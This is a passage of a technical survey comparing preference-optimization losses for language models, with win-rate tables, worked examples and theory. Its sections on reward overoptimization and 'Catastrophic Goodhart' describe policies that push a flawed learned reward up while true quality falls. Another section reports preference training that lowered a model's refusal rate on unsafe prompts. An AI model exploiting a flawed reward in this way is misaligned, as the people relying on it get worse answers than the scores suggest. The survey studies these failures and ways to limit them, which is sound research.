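Ji and colleagues also compared the trained policies with π*. They drew 256 continuations of a prompt from the reference model and estimated how much each policy raised or lowered their probabilities. EXO matched π* more closely on continuations that were likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Ji and colleagues attribute this difference to the mean-seeking behavior of forward KL. But at β = 0.1, a log-odds gap of 1 multiplies the odds under π* by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Because π* is so sharp, a loss that merely sharpened the policy faster would also produce a policy that looked closer to π* after one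 pass over the data.

### Summaries and dialogues

The next experiments used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and to continue dialogues helpfully. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The table also includes results that Han and colleagues later obtained with the *f-PO* loss at α = 0.1. "Best of 128" draws 128 responses from the starting model, without any training, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

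| Training signal | Method | Summaries, % won | Dialogues, % won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| Pairs | EXO | 83.0 | 73.0 |
| Pairs | *f-PO*, α = 0.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| Reward model | DPO, forward KL version | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| Reward model | PPO | 77.0 | 66.5 |
| Reward model | EXO | 88.5 | 83.5 |
| Reward model | *f-PO*, α = 0.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Reward model | Best of 128 | 83.5 | 86.0 |

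GPT-4 compared responses to only 100 prompts for each entry, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for a win rate near 50% and 4 points near 80%. The difference between two entries has a standard error of about 6 points, or somewhat less if both models answered the same prompts.

EXO's 26-point lead over DPO on summaries is too large to be due to chance. EXO also led when the reward model scored four responses to each of 512 prompts. Its summaries scored higher than the starting model's 92.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for DPO's.

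EXO's lead over DPO is weaker evidence about the choice of divergence because both methods used β = 0.5. Ji and colleagues support their settings with a sweep on the dialogue task that included only EXO. With hard labels, EXO multiplies small reward gaps by 3.45, so DPO would need β ≈ 0.145 to target a similar policy on pairs with nearly equal rewards. DPO may have done poorly mainly because it stayed too close to the reference model.

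The results with a reward model are harder to explain this way. Both losses used the same soft labels and so had the same optimum, yet EXO still led by 18.5 points on summaries, which is more than three standard errors, and by 8 points on dialogues.

One possible cause is that, with very sharp soft labels, training with forward KL uses little information beyond which response is best, while reverse KL uses the whole ranking. Suppose four responses have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Ji and colleagues divided rewards by 0.1 before turning them into soft labels, so the best response gets a label of 0.99995. At the start of training, a forward KL step raises the probability of the best response and lowers the other three almost equally. A reverse KL step changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward is from the average, so it raises the top two and lowers the bottom two.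 Less extreme labels would narrow this difference.

PPO's results are also hard to explain by mode-seeking alone. PPO minimizes reverse KL, as EXO does, but it trailed EXO by 11.5 points on summaries and 17 on dialogues. On dialogues it also trailed the forward KL version of DPO. Evidently, how a method optimizes a divergence can matter as much as its direction.

Ji and colleagues also varied how β is split between the policy (β_π) and the reward (β_r). They kept the product of the two at β = 0.05, so the target policy stayed the same. EXO's win rate on dialogues was 81.0% at β_π = 0.05, 77.0% at 0.1, 83.5% at 0.5 and 76.5% at 1. There is no steady trend, and sampling noise could account for most of the variation.

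The EXO paper's largest experiment trained the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 to follow instructions. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to human raters. The human comparison covered 100 instructions with three raters each.

### The sweep over α

Han and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on dialogue pairs with a range of α values. The win rate changed smoothly with α, approaching EXO's as α went to 0 and DPO's as α went to 1, and was highest at α = 0.1. They then compared six divergences, using this α for the alpha-divergence. The alpha-divergence generally did best, sometimes beating DPO's win rate by 20 points or more, and the Jeffrey divergence was also competitive.

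The sweep supports moving away from DPO's end of the scale at β = 0.5, but it is weak evidence that α = 0.1 is better than EXO. α = 0.1 leads by 7.5 points on dialogues, little more than one standard error, and by 1 point on summaries. Choosing the best of several α values by the same kind of noisy win rate also tends to inflate the winner's score.

Han and colleagues took the DPO, EXO and PPO results from Ji and colleagues rather than rerunning those methods, but one number differs. Their table gives a win rate of 84.5% for EXO trained with a reward model on summaries, while the EXO paper gives 88.5%. The other baseline win rates agree. With 84.5%, *f-PO* appears to be 3 points ahead of EXO, but with 88.5% it is 1 point behind. EXO also did better against the summaries that people had preferred, winning 64.0% of those comparisons to *f-PO*'s 60.0%. So *f-PO* did not beat EXO on summaries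 when both used a reward model.

The two methods also used different settings there. *f-PO* used β_π = 0.35 and EXO used 0.5, which gives *f-PO* a sharper target. Han and colleagues do not report diversity or KL to the reference model, so the sweep can't show whether a lower α improves the trade-off or only moves along it.

### One shared starting model

Kim and colleagues ran the competing losses themselves, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model and using the same learning rate, batch size and β of 0.1. They trained on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses, again on 100 prompts. The team also estimated entropy from five responses to each prompt.

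| Loss | % won against starting model | % won against preferred responses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 33.5 | 3.51 |
| DPO | 71.5 | 48.5 | 2.80 |
| *f-PO*, reverse KL (EXO) | 70.5 | 49.5 | 2.32 |
| *f-PO*, α = 0.1 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 2.30 |
| *f-PO*, Jeffrey | 68.0 | 51.5 | 2.44 |
| *f-PO*, Jensen–Shannon | 76.0 | 54.5 | 2.53 |
| f-DPO, penalty KL(π_ref‖π) | 55.5 | 34.5 | 3.35 |
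| χPO | 72.0 | 53.5 | 2.37 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 71.5 | 48.5 | 2.90 |
| BPO, SBA | 77.0 | 57.0 | 3.01 |

EXO's lead over DPO in Ji and colleagues' study disappears in Kim and colleagues' study, and the results suggest that this is largely because of β. At β = 0.5, Ji and colleagues' DPO model won 58.0% of its dialogue comparisons with the starting model, and their EXO model won 73.0%. At β = 0.1, Kim and colleagues' DPO model won 71.5%, as one would expect if DPO at 0.1 behaves roughly like EXO at 0.5. The evidence is indirect, since the studies also used different optimizers, dialogues and starting models.

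EXO at β = 0.1 has about the same win rate as DPO but much lower entropy, and the other three *f-PO* models also have lower entropy than DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower entropy to weaker mode-covering, but the lower effective temperature of these losses explains it equally well, and there are no DPO runs at smaller β to distinguish the two explanations.

f-DPO with the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) lies at the other end. It kept nearly all of the starting model's entropy but gained little in quality, which suggests that it did not move far.

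The SBA version of BPO has the best win rates in the table and higher entropy than DPO. It also does better than DPO on two other diversity measures, the overlap between responses to the same prompt and the share of distinct words in each response. If this result holds up, SBA improves on DPO rather than just making a different trade-off between win rate and diversity, because both methods have the same target policy.

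However, the evidence for higher quality is weak. SBA's win rate is higher than DPO's by 5.5 points against the starting model (standard error about 6) and by 8.5 points against the preferred responses (standard error about 7). These results use the best of eight values of SBA's parameter λ. Across all eight, the win rate against the preferred responses ranged from 46.0% to 57.0% and averaged 51.8%, only about 3 points above DPO's. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, which sampling noise alone could produce, although the win rate rose and then fell fairly regularly as λ increased.

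The experiments accidentally test effectively the same loss twice, which gives another idea of the noise. KLIEP and SBA at λ = 0 differ only by a constant factor of 4, which the RMSprop optimizer should largely cancel. Yet KLIEP won 48.5% of comparisons with the preferred responses, and SBA at λ = 0 won 53.5%.

To keep training stable, Kim and colleagues also modified the BPO losses so that the odds e^(−Δ) cannot fall below 0.01. A pair therefore stops affecting the model once q exceeds 0.99. Without this limit, a pair at q = 0.99 under the best λ would have over 100 times the weight it had at the start of training. Like label smoothing, the limit stops the margin from growing without bound. This may partly explain why SBA preserves entropy, so a fair test would limit DPO's margins too.

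*f-PO* does not show the same loss of diversity in the summarization results. For this task, Kim and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.5 and compared the best version of each family from the dialogue task. The results below are for a sampling temperature of 0.25.

| Loss | % won against starting model | % won against preferred summaries | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
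| DPO | 63.0 | 47.0 | 0.276 |
| χPO | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.258 |
| *f-PO*, Jensen–Shannon | 70.5 | 52.5 | 0.302 |
| BPO, SBA | 71.0 | 61.0 | 0.318 |

Jensen–Shannon now has higher entropy than DPO, contrary to what both the mode-seeking account and the effective temperature predict. The low sampling temperature makes all the entropies small, so the gap may not mean much. Still, the dialogue result does not generalize to this task.

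None of these three studies tuned β separately for each loss. Ji and colleagues varied it only for EXO, Han and colleagues copied most of their baselines, and Kim and colleagues used one value per task for all losses. Tang and colleagues tuned β for each loss, but they included only one loss from the tables above, DPO. Kim and colleagues also did not report KL to the reference model, and a policy can be far from that model and still have high entropy.

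### Benchmarks on larger models

Han and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The "Base" runs started from models fine-tuned on open data, and the "Instruct" runs from the developers' released chat versions. They used the SimPO margin, which leaves out the reference model. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 instructions with the trained model's. The AlpacaEval win rates below correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard compares the trained model's answers to 500 difficult queries with those of an earlier GPT-4 model.

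| Starting model | α | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: *f-PO* | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: *f-PO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 0.99 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.925 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 Base | 0.99 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.99 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

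*f-PO* beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. Kim and colleagues report standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points for similar models on that benchmark. The only clearly larger gain is 4.8 points for Llama 3 Base on Arena-Hard. At α = 0.99, the weights are almost identical to SimPO's, so the divergence is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Han and colleagues also took the SimPO results from an earlier paper, set the learning rate separately for each model, and reported the best result over a range of α.

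The best α was close to EXO's end of the scale in the Pythia experiments but close to DPO's end in these larger runs. This may be because the other settings in each experiment had been chosen for a loss near that end. The Pythia runs used settings from the EXO paper, including a β chosen with the help of EXO runs. The larger runs followed settings from the SimPO paper, whose loss has the same logistic form as DPO's.

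Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the loss. With a newer version of the preference dataset for Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.7% to 53.7% and DPO's from 40.3% to 48.2%. Kim and colleagues state that *f-PO* used the older version, but Han and colleagues name the newer one in their appendix. If the appendix is right, *f-PO*'s 45.3% should be compared with SimPO's 53.7%, not 44.7%.

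On the newer data, Kim and colleagues combined the SBA loss with the SimPO margin and reached 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 53.7% and 36.5% for SimPO. On Mistral Base, adding SBA raised DPO from 15.1% to 19.1% and SimPO from 21.5% to 23.7%, matching *f-PO*. The gain over DPO is larger than the noise, but the gains over SimPO are small. For the SimPO version on Mistral, they trained with a mixture of the SBA and logistic losses and limited the odds above and below.

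### Images

Li and colleagues tested DMPO, the reverse KL loss for diffusion models, on images generated from text prompts. They report that it scored higher than earlier preference-tuning methods on PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people would prefer. This agrees with EXO's results on text, but the comparison has the same problem. DMPO uses EXO's loss with hard labels, so it also stretches reward gaps. The higher PickScore therefore does not show whether DMPO gives better images at the same distance from the reference model or only moves farther from it.

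### Sampling new responses during training

A policy that generates new responses throughout training can find good answers that no fixed dataset contains, but it can also stop exploring. In Wang's mathematics experiments with APO, the model generated eight answers to a problem at each step, and a rule was used to mark each one right or wrong.

The experiments compared five methods. Two were APO with different rules for changing α during training, one of which chose α so that about half of the eight answers contributed effectively to each update. The third kept α at 0.6, the fourth used forward KL throughout, and the fifth was GSPO, a reinforcement learning method without an explicit target distribution. All five performed similarly, so neither changing α during training nor moving away from forward KL clearly increased reward.

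The policy did collapse when α was below about 0.3, and Wang suggests this happened because the target was already concentrated on the few correct answers. The formula for the target supports this. In a group of eight answers, the target gives 75% of the probability to the correct answer if there is only one, and 88% to the correct answers combined if there are four. Reverse KL then adds little useful concentration and makes it easier for the policy to drop some of the correct answers.

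APO measures distance from the previous step's policy, not from the original model. Small steps can therefore take the policy far from the original model, and the result does not show where any α falls on the reward–KL curve for a fixed reference model.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* defines the target of its method, α-DPG, as the starting model's distribution with the incorrect answers removed and the rest rescaled. This target is the limit of π* as β goes to zero when every answer is either right or wrong. If 10% of the starting model's answers to a problem are correct, the target's KL to the starting model is log 10, or about 2.3.

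The paper tests α-DPG on proving theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It measures precision, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage, the share of theorems that the model proves at least once in many attempts. Training close to forward KL gave higher coverage than earlier methods, and moving toward reverse KL raised precision but lowered coverage somewhat.

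Changing α appears to move the policy along a curve between precision and coverage, but this curve has a different origin from the one produced by changing β. Every α in the experiment had the same target, and a policy that matched it exactly would prove every theorem within the starting model's reach on the first attempt. That policy would have the highest possible precision and lose no coverage, so the trade-off arises only because training falls short of the target.

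## Reward overoptimization and the limits of matching the target

Overoptimization happens when training raises the learned reward without improving true quality, or while making it worse. A closer match to the target policy cannot prevent it, because the target is built from the learned reward. If the learned reward is r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error, the target is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(e(x,y)/β)

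An error of e in a response's reward multiplies its probability in the target by exp(e/β) before rescaling. Every f-divergence with a strictly convex generator is minimized at this wrong target, so changing the divergence does not remove the error. DPO has the same problem because its margins act as rewards fitted to the same limited data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization in DPO, IPO and the hinge-loss method SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

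### A wrong reward on a rare response

Suppose we split response A in the running example into two answers, both with a true reward of 0. The common one, still called A, has π_ref = 0.499, and the rare one, D, has π_ref = 0.001. Suppose also that D's learned reward is 6 instead of 0, while the other learned rewards stay the same.

Such an error can easily come from too little data. In 1,000 pairs drawn from π_ref, D appears about twice. It should win about 35% of its comparisons, so it has about a one in eight chance of winning both. If it does, and each response has its own reward, the maximum likelihood estimate of D's reward is infinite.

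| Policy | Probability of D | KL to π_ref | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.001 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Target, β = 2 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.126 | 0.78 | 1.94 | 1.18 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.923 | 6.17 | 5.67 | 0.14 |

As β falls, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then collapses. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where true reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL to the reference model before declining. The square root makes sense because a small policy change shifts the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts KL in proportion to the square of that size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must also depend on the number of comparisons used to train the learned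 reward.

### What the choice of divergence can still do

The choice of divergence can limit the damage if training stops before the policy reaches the target. Suppose β = 1 and each response has its own adjustable score. At the start of training, the exact gradient of reverse KL raises C's score 49 times as fast as D's, because it averages over the policy's responses, which rarely include D. The exact gradient of forward KL raises C's score only twice as fast as D's, because D has 12.6% of the target's probability.

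With soft-labeled pairs from π_ref, the ratio is 49 for EXO and 105 for DPO. D appears in only 0.2% of pairs, and DPO's weight levels off when a label is very lopsided. DPO, the pair loss for forward KL, is therefore the safest of the four here, although exact forward KL is the least safe. In a real network, responses share parameters, so raising C may also raise D.

Smoothing hard labels also helps, because it bounds the margin and so stops D's two lucky wins from increasing its probability without limit. But a margin capped at m = 6.9 still lets the odds between two responses change by a factor of up to exp(m/β), which is about 1,000 at β = 1 and about 10³⁰ at β = 0.1.

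A policy that cannot match the target may also leave out rare responses. This mode-seeking helps only while the wrongly rewarded response, D, is a minor mode of the target. At β = 1, dropping D and rescaling the other probabilities proportionally gives a reverse KL of 0.135 and raises the true reward to 1.35, although the forward KL is infinite. At β = 0.5, D dominates the target, and a policy that always answers D has a reverse KL of only 0.080.

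### When a KL penalty fails

The size of a learned reward's largest errors matters as much as its average error. A reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for such a learned reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL to the reference model, yet its true quality need not be any better than the reference model's.

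The policy achieves this by producing extreme responses slightly more often. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 2 to the average reward, but the KL is only 0.006. For heavy-tailed rewards, the sum Z that normalizes π* is infinite at every β, so the target policy does not exist.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that quality has no upper limit and that the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

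They examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, and its KL would be 13.35 because the sequence was so improbable under the reference model. These results are reassuring about the two models, but a light-tailed reward can still be wrong about a particular response, as in the running example.

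### χPO and the chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty where data are thin. A reward model learns from responses drawn from π_ref, so its errors are small on average under π_ref. The question is how much larger they can be under the trained policy π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer:

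|E_π[e]| ≤ √(Cov(π) · E_{π_ref}[e²]), where Cov(π) = E_π[π/π_ref]

Cov(π) is the coverage coefficient, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence with generator ½(u − 1)². A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees that the reward model stays accurate on average, but a small KL does not. In the altered example, the mean squared error under π_ref is 0.036. The target at β = 0.5 has Cov = 851, so the bound on the error is 5.54, almost exactly the amount by which the learned reward overstates the true one. The same policy has a KL of only 6.17. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.5, over 80 times the KL.

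Since f-DPO does not work with the chi-squared penalty alone, Huang and colleagues add KL to it. The generator is then ½(z − 1)² + z log z, where z = π_θ/π_ref. Its derivative, apart from a constant, is the new link function

φ(z) = z + log z

χPO replaces DPO's log z with φ(z):

L = −E[log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l))]

The version they analyze also clips the difference inside σ to [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward. For large z, z dominates, so a response's probability can grow only about linearly with its reward. The best policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of about 1 + R/β, while the limit under KL is exp(R/β).

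Near the reference model, χPO's penalty is twice as steep as KL, so χPO's β must be half of DPO's for a fair comparison. The table uses the wrong reward for D.

| Optimum | A | B | C | D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.156 | 0.255 | 0.462 | 0.126 | 1.18 |
| χPO, β = 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.341 | 0.479 | 0.009 | 1.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.923 | 0.14 |
| χPO, β = 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.264 | 0.700 | 0.018 | 1.66 |

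χPO does not detect the error. It distrusts every large increase in the probability of a rare response, including justified ones. If D really deserved a reward of 6, the last policy would earn only 1.77, while DPO at β = 0.5 would earn 5.67.

### What χPO guarantees

Let π_c be any policy we would like to compete with. Huang and colleagues prove that, with β suitably chosen and with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's true average reward falls short of π_c's by at most

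V · e^(2R) · √(Cov(π_c) · log(|Π|/δ)/n), up to a constant

Here n is the number of pairs, Π is the set of candidate policies, and V limits the difference in implicit reward between any two responses. The bound depends on the coverage of one good policy (called single-policy concentrability in offline reinforcement learning), whereas comparable bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered candidate. In the running example, the target for the correct rewards at β = 1 has Cov = 1.75, but a policy that always answers D has Cov = 1,000. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem where χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, while DPO's shrinks only as 1/log n even with the best β.

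The theorem has several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both responses in each pair come from π_ref.
- Π contains the optimal policy under χPO's own penalty.
- Implicit rewards are bounded, which clipping can enforce.
- The best β depends on Cov(π_c), which is unknown in practice. A β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to Cov(π_c) instead of its square root.

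The factor e^(2R) is also large, about 163,000 for rewards between 0 and 6, so the theorem describes how the error scales but does not give a usable number. Huang and colleagues prove that without a Bradley–Terry reward, when preferences may be circular, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based only on single-policy coverage.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting.

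| β | Passes over the data | χPO, % won | DPO, % won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is far less sensitive to long training and a small β. The difference is too large to come from the factor of two in the penalty's steepness, since χPO at β = 0.005 also does much better than DPO at β = 0.05 after four passes. But the best result for each method is nearly the same, and the gap of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard errors. A developer who stops DPO after one pass at a sensible β gains little from switching.

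*Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports chi-squared penalties outside language modeling. It applies them to the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, and proves that optimizing an imperfect reward with this penalty improves the true reward. In its simulated environments, chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to penalty strength and often gave higher true reward.

### How much coverage learning needs

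Whether coverage is necessary at all depends on the penalty and on how one measures success. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, measure success by the regularized objective, which is true reward minus the penalty. They count the samples needed to come within ω of its maximum. Leaving out a factor for the complexity of the reward models, the results are

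about C*/(βω) for the usual KL penalty

about 1/(cβω) for a generator whose second derivative is at least c > 0

C* measures how well π_ref covers the best policy. In the lower bound for KL, C* is the largest ratio π*/π_ref, and no algorithm can avoid a factor of that size in the worst case. The upper bound uses a related measure that also accounts for how well rewards generalize between responses. For chi-squared, c = 1 and the formula does not depend on coverage.

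The KL algorithm needs pessimism, which means subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each learned reward before computing the policy. Without it, the policy trained on the wrong reward in the altered example loses 4.26 on the KL-regularized objective at β = 0.5. Under a pure chi-squared penalty with generator ½(u − 1)², the loss is at most E_{π_ref}[e²]/(2β), which is 0.036 here.

Good data still matters with a chi-squared penalty. Zhao and colleagues explain that the penalty is strong enough to keep both the learned policy and the best regularized policy close to π_ref. If an excellent response is very rare in the data, even the regularized optimum hardly uses it. Huang and colleagues compare true rewards without subtracting a penalty, so their bound still depends on coverage. When β is very small, the lower bound for KL instead grows as 1/ω², the usual rate for learning without a penalty.

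Neither result covers the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), because the second derivative of its generator approaches zero for large u. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that coverage of the best policy is enough for the 1/ω rate for this penalty too; the earlier bound was 1/ω². Their algorithm is again pessimistic. Their lower bound does not contain the coverage coefficient, so it is still unclear whether this penalty needs coverage as much as KL does.

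These analyses assume that the reference model generated the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows another policy to generate the data and extends the theory to sequences of decisions. The coverage condition then compares the best policy with the policy that generated the data.

Collecting new comparisons during training can fill the gaps. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a broad class of f-divergence penalties, an algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain responses has a total shortfall over T rounds that grows only as log T. The bound depends on the generator f through a constant, the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over the policies involved, where u = π/π_ref. This constant is 1 for the usual KL penalty, but for KL(π_ref‖π) it equals the largest ratio π/π_ref, which can be very large.

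### Likelihood displacement

Even with correct labels, training can move probability to responses that nobody compared. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the margin, which also rises when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

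Some displacement is correct. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the policy implies, so the probability of a response that won by luck can correctly fall. Many recorded winners are also not the best possible answer. In the original three-response example, excluding pairs of identical responses, matching π* exactly would lower the average log-probability of recorded winners by 0.10 at β = 0.5 and by 5.8 at β = 0.1.

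Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred response, which is harmful when that probability moves to worse responses. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from as high as 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so a unit step raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. The step widens the margin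 between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also makes the model more likely to answer "Yes".

Switching from DPO to EXO changes only the size of this step, so it can slow the effect but not stop it. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in a 410-million-parameter model, where both chosen and rejected responses became less likely and probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely.

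Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals to others, and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in each preference pair are. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

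### Nonconvex generators

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (ICLR 2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues look for a penalty in f-DPO that limits displacement. They first prove that f need not be convex. If f′ has a limit at zero, the f-DPO loss follows from the penalized objective exactly when that limit is −∞, a condition that ensures every response keeps some probability.

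Pipano and colleagues then show that the same loss follows from an objective that penalizes changes only for responses in the dataset. Suppose f has its minimum at some c ≤ 1, and an unseen response has at least as high a reward as the seen ones. At the optimum of this weaker objective, every seen response has at most c times its reference probability, and the rest of the probability can go to unseen responses. For DPO's usual generator, t log t, c is 0.37, and for χPO's it is 0.57. They therefore call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. They describe this condition as necessary but do not prove that it is sufficient.

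The condition does not distinguish between losses, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the full divergence or the f-DPO loss. For example, the generator t log t − t + 1 has its minimum at 1 and so meets the condition, but it gives exactly the DPO loss.

The SquaredPO loss uses f(t) = ½(log t)², whose derivative is (log t)/t. Compared with DPO, it divides β by the ratio π_θ/π_ref for each response, so the penalty grows as a response becomes less likely. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a reward gap of 2 requires DPO's two log-ratios to differ by 200. SquaredPO can represent the same gap by leaving the winner unchanged and lowering the loser to about 2% of its reference probability. This explains the reduced displacement more directly than the position of f's minimum does. The loss is also ambiguous, because (log t)/t has the same value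 at t = 2 and t = 4, so it treats a response whose probability has doubled the same as one whose probability has quadrupled.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO, % won | χPO, % won | DPO, % won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

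SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but no method improved much on the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, the three methods were within half a point of each other after one pass. However, SquaredPO reduced displacement. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept becoming less likely through all four passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a small Qwen model and other data, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. All summarization runs used the same β, chosen because it is standard for DPO, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit DPO would have gained with a larger β.

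### f-GRPO and f-HAL

Preference data can also protect a policy that learns from a flawed reward model. Haldar and colleagues extend their variational losses, which use chosen and rejected responses, to scalar rewards. They start from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average reward.

f-GRPO treats the above-average responses as chosen and the rest as rejected. Within each group, it weights the chosen ones in proportion to exp(r)/π_old and the rejected ones in proportion to exp(−r)/π_old, where π_old is the policy that sampled them. It then applies the critic's link function and the conjugate f*, as in the offline loss. In practice, the algorithm also multiplies each term by how far the reward is from the group average, measured in standard deviations.

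f-HAL (hybrid alignment loss) combines this with the offline loss on preference data:

L = λ · L_offline + (1 − λ) · L_f-GRPO

Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited group size and a suitable link, repeated f-GRPO updates raise the average reward until it reaches the maximum. This is desirable if the reward is an exact check of a mathematical answer. If the reward is learned, it is the extreme case of overoptimization, and in the altered example the policy would end up always answering D. The above-average and below-average groups also never overlap, so every f-divergence between them is at its maximum, and the generator matters only through the updates it produces.

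For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy, in percent, after training on one of the datasets, LIMR.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 71.7 | 60.6 | 43.3 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
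| f-GRPO, chi-squared | 72.6 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| f-GRPO, Jensen–Shannon | 72.5 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 4.8 |

The gains over GRPO are about one point on the two larger benchmarks and inconsistent on the others. Across both model sizes and all three datasets, most versions of f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO, but no generator was best in every case. Average ranks make differences of a fraction of a point look important.

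For the safety experiments, they trained general Qwen2.5 models on pairs of compliant and refusing responses. The on-policy methods used a learned reward model. The overall score is the average of robustness to harmful requests and performance on general tasks. The last three rows are means over six divergences, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | 7B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
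| DPO | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| f-GRPO (λ = 0) | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| f-HAL (λ = ½) | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Offline loss only (λ = 1) | 58.3 | 48.4 |

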